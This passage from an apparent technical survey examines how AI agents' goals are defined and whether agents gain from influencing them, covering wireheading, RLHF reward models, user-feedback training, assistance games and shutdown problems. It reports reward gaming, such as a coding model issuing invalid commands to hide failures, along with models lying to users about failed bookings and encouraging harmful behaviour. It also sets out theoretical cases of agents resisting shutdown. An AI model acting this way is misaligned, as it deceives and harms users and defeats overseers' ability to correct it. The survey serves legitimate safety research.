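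Both designs can produce contradictory behaviour. An agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it takes, may already plan around changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available action, may ignore them.

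These results rest on assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. An agent whose reward function others can read might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The reward function must also base rewards on the state of the world and not directly on its own parameters. For the agent that plans around changes, the function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.

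### Value learners

A value learner infers its goal from evidence, unlike the agent in the grid world, which takes its reward function as given. Dewey (2011) proposed such an agent in *Learning What to Value* because reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. The designers specify what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function.

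*Value learners & wireheading* explains that Dewey's agent scores each possible history by the mixture of utility functions it would hold if that history occurred, as in the formula for $V(\pi)$ in the previous section. The complete history, including the part that depends on the agent's own choices, determines the goal.

The post introduces the rule with the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. A message that arrives during the flight will determine which delivery has value. Under Dewey's rule, a delivery to the address in the message has full value, so the drone has a reason to wait for the message. But if any message containing an address counts as evidence, the drone does just as well by sending itself the nearer address.

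Whether Dewey's design passes therefore depends on the evidence rule that the designers supply. The drone is learning a fact if the rule treats the message as a report of where the customer wanted the sandwich and gives no weight to forgeries, but the general definition doesn't require such a rule.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the opening by restricting the agent's actions. *Wireheading* is what an agent does when it alters its reward sensor to report the maximum. In their model, an action $a$ produces a state $s$, and a person whose utility function is the true one issues a reward equal to the utility of $s$. The agent sees a reward $r$, which may differ from the one issued if the agent has interfered with its sensor. It uses $r$ as evidence and rules out every utility function that would have given $s$ a different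 score. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s,r)\, u(s),$$

where $B$ stands for the agent's predictions about states and observed rewards, and $C$ for its beliefs about utility functions.

Without a further restriction, this agent wireheads just as a reward maximiser does. Every utility function consistent with the evidence gives $s$ a score of exactly $r$, so their average is also $r$, and the formula reduces to expected observed reward.

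Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess player that can either reach a neutral position or lose. Losing scores −1 under $u_1$, the true function, and 1 under $u_2$. A neutral position scores 0 under both. The agent gives $u_1$ a probability of two thirds, so losing with an unaltered sensor has an expected value of $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. But if it loses and also rigs its sensor to report 1, the evidence rules out $u_1$. The agent then becomes certain of $u_2$, under which the loss is worth 1, so it chooses to lose and rig the sensor.

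The restriction compares the agent's two sets of beliefs. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might produce, $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward. In other words, the reward it expects to observe must have the same probabilities as the reward it would expect from its beliefs about utility functions alone. In the lost position, those beliefs give a reward of 1 a probability of one third. Fixing the sensor makes that reward certain, so the restriction forbids it. For any permitted action,

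$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s,r) = C(u).$$

This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading, but they must ensure that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is intact.

In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, Everitt and Hutter found that an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a sensor that reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

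Because the restriction applies only to averages, it can make learning unriggable without making it uninfluenceable. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally likely, an action that made the sensor swap rewards of 1 and −1 would satisfy the restriction, even though the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter reply that interfering with a sensor normally takes deliberate effort, which the restricted agent has no incentive to make. Their proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open question.

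They expect the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning and in apprenticeship learning, where an agent may ask a person what to do. Both depend on signals that the agent could manipulate to learn an easier utility function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person's reward function as fixed but unknown, passes the test under its own assumptions. So does an agent that pursues the reward function it would have had under a fixed default policy.

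### A frozen reward model

Language models acquire much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that predicts which output people would prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

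where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model's policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

If the developers freeze the reward model before this stage, the scheme passes the test, because the reward model is then fixed in the past and no response can change how it scores later ones. For a language model, "the objective" here means whatever the training reinforces, which the trained model may not have as an explicit goal.

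A fixed reward model can still be a poor measure of what people want, because it is a proxy built from a limited set of comparisons, and a model trained against it learns to exploit its errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports two ways that a model trained to write critiques raised its reward without changing the scoring rule. The developers first rewarded the model for how much of the human critiques its own covered. It learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark performance. With a different measure and longer training, it repeated identical critiques, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final results fell.

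The reward model also comes after its training data, in which people compare responses that the language model usually wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what can happen while that data is being collected. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time.

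The resulting comparisons nevertheless favoured the keyword. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred response contained it, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. A comparison records which response is better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%.

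To check that the damage could pass through the reward model alone, Hahm and colleagues used the same comparisons to train two models that had no built-in link between the keyword and quality. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. They also tried four independent reward models that did not favour the keyword. When they used these to select the best of several responses from the original model, the keyword still became more common, because the responses containing it were better. Freezing an independent reward model thus blocks the model's influence on the scorer, but the scorer can still reinforce an unwanted trait that correlates with quality.

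These experiments show that a model's outputs can influence its reward model, but they are not evidence that a model would be motivated to use that influence. Hahm and colleagues created the link between keyword and quality themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and train a new reward model on them. This puts part of the definition in the model's future, but it creates an incentive to influence that part only if the optimisation spans multiple rounds of this process.

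Suppose a model can give candid answers, which score 5 in this round and 5 in the next. It could instead give answers that score 4 now but make the raters more lenient, so that it scores 10 in the next round. Training that counts only this round's score favours the candid answers, 5 to 4. Training that adds up both rounds favours the answers that make raters lenient, 14 to 10. In ordinary repeated RLHF, each round reinforces responses according to the current reward model's scores, so nothing rewards a response for its effect on the next round. The incentive to influence raters would appear if developers trained a model on its total reward across updates, or kept whichever version earned the best ratings several rounds later. It would also appear if a model already had goals of its own and chose its answers with its next training round in mind.

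Extra rounds can even undo some damage. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, each time retraining the original model with a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The keyword spread quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both responses in many of the new comparisons contained the keyword, so those comparisons no longer rewarded it. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

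### Feedback from the person in the conversation

A company can train a model directly on its users' approval instead of using a frozen reward model. The user rates a reply after the model gives it, so the reply can change the user's state of mind and, through it, the rating that the model is rewarded for. The model can therefore influence the definition of its values within a single conversation.

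In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences with simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model towards the highly rated conversations and away from the poorly rated ones. About 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of use: therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

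Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave honest reports of it low ratings. In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead, and it raised its score by influencing the users who would rate it.

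Williams and colleagues also varied the share of simulated users who would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, since most real users would not. Even when only 2% were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely changed, and with 2% of users vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's.

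Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking conversations with filtering, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

The study's main weakness is its use of simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic in the advice conversations. They cite work with real people by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead raters about whether answers are correct. The study also provides little evidence about longer-range influence, because training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two.

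In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described how it trains its model Composer on interactions with real users. It releases a new version every five hours, according to a summary on daily.dev. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. This is the company's own account, and it concerns gaps in the reward scheme, with no sign that Composer manipulated users. But in the first case the model's behaviour did determine which evidence was used to train it.

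Agents can also take an interest in the scoring process during testing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

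### AI feedback under written principles

Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model that compares responses according to a written list of principles, as Bai and colleagues did in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The list is a past fact, and the model in training cannot edit it. But the judging model's interpretation of the list determines which response wins, so in practice that interpretation sets the goal.

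If the developers freeze both the principles and the judge, the scheme passes for the same reason a frozen reward model does. If they revise the principles after watching the model, or use each new version of the model as the next judge, the definition moves into the model's future. As with repeated human feedback, this creates an incentive to influence the definition only if the optimisation spans those changes.

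A fixed judge can still be a poor proxy. The rankings Hahm and colleagues got from GPT-4.1 passed on the keyword preference, though GPT-4.1 did not have that preference itself. Williams and colleagues gave one of their filtering models a list of principles to apply, and it did not clearly outperform the other filters. They expect AI judges to be gameable in general because a judge, like a person, has access to only part of what a model has done. But a model normally has no information about the particular judge that will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that judges tend to share, whereas a model in conversation with a user can adapt to that person.

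| Scheme | What fixes the goal | When | Does the objective reach past that moment? | What the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with a changeable reward function | The function in force at each later step | While the agent acts | Yes | An easier goal |
| Current reward function, planning around changes | The function in force when the agent chooses | Before each choice | Yes, but the present function scores everything | Protection from correction |
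| Current reward function, ignoring changes | The function in force when the agent chooses | Before each choice | Yes, but the present function scores everything | Nothing from changing or protecting the function |
| Dewey's value learner | The evidence rule applied to the whole history | At the end of the history | Yes | An easier goal, unless the evidence rule prevents it |
| Value reinforcement learning, unrestricted | The observed reward | After the action | Yes | An easier goal |
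| Value reinforcement learning, restricted | The observed reward | After the action | Yes | No expected shift in its goal, for a single action |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | The reward model | Before optimisation | Yes, but the agent can no longer change the reward model | High scores from the reward model's errors |
| RLHF with repeated rounds | Each round's reward model | Between rounds | Only if optimisation spans rounds | More lenient raters, if it does |
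| Training on live user ratings | The user's rating | After the reply | Yes | Approval through manipulation |
| AI feedback with a fixed judge and principles | The judge's reading of the principles | Before optimisation | Yes, but the agent cannot change the judge or the text | High scores from the judge's errors |

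## Values fixed by facts that precede the agent

The historical-fact approach defines an agent's goal by the values people held before the agent acts. A frozen reward model is also fixed in advance, but it only estimates those values, and the agent would exploit errors in the estimate. When the goal is the values themselves, the agent has to find out what they were, so it has a reason to correct errors in its evidence.

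The simplest form of the approach uses a stored record, like the note that was in the envelope an hour ago. A record is easy to consult, but it holds only what its writer chose to include. A designer could instead use the values that particular people had at a stated time, whether or not anyone wrote them down, but the agent then needs a model of those people. A designer could also assume that a hidden quantity, set before the agent acts, determines what a person wants. The agent treats the person's behaviour as evidence about this quantity, so it needs a theory of how wants lead to actions. In each case the goal depends on the world's initial state, as Armstrong's stricter definition required, provided that the agent's model picks out the right fact. The goal also stays tied to that earlier time, even if people's values change afterwards.

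### Hibbard's two stages

People can't reliably write down their own values, so a designer who wants more than a record needs a machine that can learn them. This is circular, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and making a powerful AI safe takes knowledge of human values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed breaking the circle by dividing the work between two agents, the first of which learns without acting.

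The first agent watches people for a period that its designers choose. It needs to see how the world responds to actions, so many separate "surrogate" AI agents of human-level ability act in its place and talk with the people. By the end of the period it has a history $h_0$, and it reports the single program that best explains that history:

$$\lambda(h_0) = \arg\max_{q} P(h_0 \mid q)\, 4^{-|q|}.$$

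Here $P(h_0 \mid q)$ is the probability that the program $q$ would produce the observations in $h_0$, given the actions. The length of $q$ in bits is $|q|$, so each extra bit divides the program's prior weight by four. The selected program is the world-model for the second stage.

Hibbard proves that the first agent reports its model accurately and does nothing else. The report is its only action, and the score it maximises depends on a history that has already ended. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with the report, so it can't choose one for its consequences. The proof doesn't cover the surrogates, which act in the world and which Hibbard assumes are safe.

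The second agent acts for itself, and its world-model includes a model of each person. It evaluates a possible future by asking these simulated people to rate that future from 0 to 1. Hibbard prefers this to a written list of values because people can judge many particular futures that they would not have considered when writing the list.

The agent's incentives depend on whether people rate a plan before it begins or while living under it. Suppose one plan would drug everyone into contentment and another would improve everyone's health. People living under the drug plan would rate it 0.9, and people living under the health plan would rate it 0.7, so an agent that relies on people's future selves would choose the drugs. Before either plan began, the same people might rate the drugged future 0.1 and the healthy one 0.7, so an agent that relied on those ratings would choose the health plan.

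Hibbard's agent asks each person as they were at the end of the first stage. It connects the simulated person to an interactive visualisation of the future $z'$, which they explore before rating it. The utility of that future is

$$u(z') = \frac{1}{|D_0|} \sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_{d,0}(z')\big),$$

where $u_{d,0}(z')$ is the rating from person $d$'s earlier self. The function $f$ rises most steeply at low ratings, so the agent gains most by helping the people who are worst off. $D_0$ is a list, compiled by the designers, of the people who exist when the second agent starts. Without a fixed list, the agent could raise its score by creating new people who were easy to please.

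The second agent can still manipulate real people, but this doesn't change how their earlier selves in the model would rate the result. The protection weakens if the agent updates its values, because the new ratings come from people it has had time to influence. Hibbard suggests that the agent should periodically relearn everyone's values, and that the people on the current list could decide who joins the next one. He acknowledges that this may be risky.

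Hibbard offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. The simulated people visualise a short interval of a future without living in it. He argues that the agent would at least not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that outcome nearly the lowest possible rating. This argument assumes that the world-model predicts the future and people's reactions to it well enough for the ratings to be meaningful.

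### Direct learning

Direct learning does without simulated raters. The agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown, $\theta$, and updates its beliefs about it on whatever data $D$ the user provides:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the agent's prior, and the likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a user with preferences $\theta$ would provide the data $D$.

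Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions for their result that such an agent's only motive towards the user's data is to make it more informative:

- The data affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a user's answer were also a public vote, the agent might want to sway it for its effect on other people.
- The intended reward function has no direct effect on the state of the world. Otherwise, the agent might seek the user's data for what it reveals about the world as well as about their preferences.
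- Rewards don't depend on the data itself. If the intended function gave credit for praise, the agent would gain by obtaining praise that taught it nothing.

Under these assumptions, the data can affect the reward only through the agent's later choices, so it is worth only as much as it improves them. That can still make coercion worthwhile to the agent. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for someone's house and thinks the person is equally likely to want either one. The right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. A polite question identifies the right plan four times in five, so acting on the answer is worth 8 on average. Hours of forceful interrogation would identify it every time, raising the value to 10. The agent therefore interrogates the person unless its candidate reward functions deduct more than 2 for the ordeal, and direct learning does not ensure that they do.

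The likelihood is another weakness. The agent never observes $\theta$, so it can't use data to check how $\theta$ leads to behaviour, and the designer has to specify the connection. A common choice is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually pick the best action when the stakes are high and choose almost at random when the stakes are low. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, so an agent that relies on it could misinterpret that data.

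### Assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns direct learning into a game for two players. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. In the version used by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the game begins by drawing an initial state and the reward parameters $\theta$ from a fixed distribution. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. Both players then act at every step and receive the same reward, which they try to maximise in total:

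$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right].$$

Here $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight. Neither player's actions change $\theta$. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive for deception found in RLHF, because the assistant's reward depends on what the human wants, not on the feedback the human gives. It also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to resolve its uncertainty.

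The human's best way of teaching depends on what the assistant already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the human and the assistant both know the prior, so both can work out the assistant's current beliefs. What the assistant learns from the human's action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both sides learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions.

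Earlier experiments used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The reward is 1 for each block a player correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing because most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong.

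Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts rewards and the human's actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses they had not seen in training:

| Who builds | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
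| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and the players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

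These results show that an assistant can plan usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. They provide little evidence about manipulation, because an assistant that can only move around and place or break blocks has no way to change what the player wants. Success also depends on the model of the human used in training, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained with a poor model may do badly with real people.

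### Preferences visible in the world

People were acting on their preferences long before the agent arrived, and their actions shaped the environment it finds. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of that environment as evidence of what people want. In its example, Alice sends a robot across a room without telling it to avoid the vase in the middle. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she has been careful with it.

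Suppose the vase had a 90% chance of being broken by now if Alice didn't care about it, and a 10% chance if she did. If the robot initially considers both cases equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. But if the vase stood where she never goes, it would be intact either way, and the probability would remain 50%.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to whole histories. For each candidate $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

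$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most likely, treating Alice as noisily rational. The resulting reward function tends to score the present state highest, which would give the robot no reason to act. Shah and colleagues therefore combine the inferred reward with a stated task, such as reaching a purple door.

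"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared RLSP with three other agents in small grid worlds. One followed only the stated task. Another also received a penalty for any change to the features of the starting state. The third received a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

| Environment | Stated task only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
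|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

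In the train environment, the agent that avoided changes broke the train to keep it in one place. In the apple environment, the basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples. RLSP inferred from this that she wanted apples collected, and harvested more. The penalties could never have led to this behavior, since they only discourage change.

RLSP broke the last vase because Alice would have had no reason to go near it whether or not she cared about it. Shah and colleagues had given the algorithm her starting point. If they had instead made every starting point equally likely, some of the possible pasts would have included broken vases, and the intact vase would have been evidence about whether she cared about it.

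The robot can't forge the evidence in $s_0$, because it was complete before the robot's first action. But interpreting it takes a good deal of prior knowledge. In the experiments, RLSP had the rules of the environment and a hand-written list of relevant features, without which it couldn't tell what Alice had caused. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state. That state came from a policy already optimal for the skill, so it was much cleaner evidence than an ordinary house would provide.

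*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state more directly, as if people had chosen it from all the states the world could be in. If a short cut crosses a carpet that shows no wear, the robot should infer that people avoid walking on the carpet. As with the vase, this inference is wrong if people never had a reason to go that way.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

All these methods need a rule that connects preferences to behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines what happens if the agent has to infer that rule as well. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

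Suppose someone takes the stairs every day. They may like the stairs and choose sensibly. They may also hate the stairs and always choose what they like least, or have no preferences at all and take the stairs out of habit. Mindermann and Armstrong show that explanations of these kinds exist for every policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
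| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Further observation or questioning of the person can't rule any of these out, because the argument already assumes that the agent knows the person's entire policy, which includes their answers. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is possible. Whatever the agent does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions will be at least half the largest loss possible under any of them.

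Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A short program can build each explanation in the table from the person's policy. Every rival explanation has to produce the same policy, so none can be much simpler than those in the table. Simplicity can't even distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite. If a planner and reward function explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length.

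They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than those in the table. It would have to specify how strong every bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

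People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An agent needs such assumptions too. So even if a designer defines people's values by past facts that the agent can't influence, the designer must still supply part of what determines which reward function is theirs.

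de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, adds that people never get to demonstrate many of their values. Someone may never have run away from a scorpion in their bedroom, but an AI should still know that they don't want one there. His solution is to infer values from other values. A person who values their health probably doesn't want the scorpion, and one who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid the flu. This could help with situations that have no precedent, but it already assumes that people's values fit together rationally, so it doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions. He also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

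*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games. These games assume that a person has a utility function, and the agent is uncertain only about which one. If people's values don't form a utility function, there is no past fact about which one they have for the agent to discover.

### The off switch

Supporters of assistance games have argued that uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the machine treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better than staying on.

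Suppose a robot's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, while being switched off is worth 0. Its owner reaches for the off switch. If the robot believes she always knows whether a plan is good, it concludes this one is bad and lets her switch it off.

Now suppose the robot believes she is wrong one time in five. The chance that the plan is good and she reaches for the switch anyway is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that it is bad and she reaches for the switch is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The robot still thinks the plan is good with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, so it expects continuing to be worth about 3.8 and ignores her. If she actually never makes mistakes, the robot carries out a plan worth −10.

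*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The second condition would often fail when people have noticed something the agent has missed.

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent can also ignore people because of an error in its own reward function, even if its general model of how people choose is sound. In his example, a hidden parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the AI use $2 + 52\theta$ instead, so the risky action seems worth 2 or 54.

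The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It calculates that this action is best for either value of $\theta$, so it can only interpret a contrary order as a mistake. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. Each of these cases results in a loss of 50, which reduces the expected result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

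Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it disobeys. The result is 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an expected result of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the button works, it will, and the expected result is negative again.

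Carey tried to fix this by changing the AI's rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down, so it is no use to anyone. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise expect from then on works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proposed assistance games, had not promised obedience in every case. According to Carey, they claimed that uncertainty makes an agent open to redirection insofar as redirection is valuable. He also cites a theorem by Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, that departing from human orders does no harm on average if the agent has the correct beliefs about $\theta$ given its evidence. On this view, an agent that sometimes disobeys may be serving people better than it would by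 always following their orders.

Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which those beliefs are wrong. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the agent follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts them. Carey replies that an agent protected against some kinds of error can still ignore people because of other kinds. He would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code than on the prior and reward function being flawless.

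*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that making a system too uncertain about rewards worsens its performance, so designers have to balance performance against confidence that they can shut it down.

### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with an accurate model may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* notes that it first came up in the analysis of "historical-fact shutdown", a proposal to use past facts to make an AI accept being switched off. A past fact contains limited information, so an agent that has learned all of it no longer needs the people who helped it learn.

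Suppose an AI thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be the right one. If it acts now, its best compromise scores 40 under each. If it shuts down, the humans, who know which function is right, will score 60 under that one. The AI therefore prefers shutting down to acting on its present beliefs. But if it can avoid shutdown, watch the humans until it knows which function is right, and then score 100, it will prefer to do that. It will resist shutdown even before it has finished learning, because it can already foresee that it will learn enough.

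A designer might try to prevent this by making the right function impossible to learn from human behaviour. The AI would then have no reason to defer, since it was willing to shut down only because it believed the humans' actions would suit the right function. If no observation can identify the right function, the AI will eventually act on the average of the remaining candidates, as if that average had been its goal from the start.

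If the AI ends up with the right values, its refusal to defer may do no harm. Arbital accepts this and says that a prior which reliably led to the right values would solve most of the alignment problem. But if the prior led the AI to the wrong values, people would want to correct the prior, and the AI would resist for the same reason that an agent with a fixed wrong goal resists having that goal changed. Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the AI's beliefs are correct.

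Arbital suggests looking for an agent that can believe its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after it accounts for all the evidence, including people's attempts to shut it down. Ordinary Bayesian agents instead update on those attempts and then trust their updated conclusion.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes the wider dispute between the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute objects that nobody knows how to build assistance games for a superintelligence, or how to set them up correctly even if they could be built. AssistanceZero makes some progress on the first objection, although only in a game whose goals the researchers could define exactly. It doesn't address the second, because its training houses came from a known dataset and the correct reward for every block was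 available from the start.

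## What people would have said if the agent had not acted

Direct learning requires a theory of how people's wants lead to their behaviour. The counterfactual approach instead keeps whatever learning process the designer already has, such as asking someone or reading a note. It defines the goal as the result that process would have given if the agent had followed a fixed *default policy*, such as doing nothing. The agent may act differently in reality, but its goal still depends on what would have happened under the default policy. An example is the order to pursue whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

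### Averaging over a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process $\rho$ in this way. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$. In each environment $\mu$, that policy would lead to various complete histories $h'_n$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function after each of them. Averaging over these histories gives

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h'_n} P(h'_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h'_n, \rho).$$

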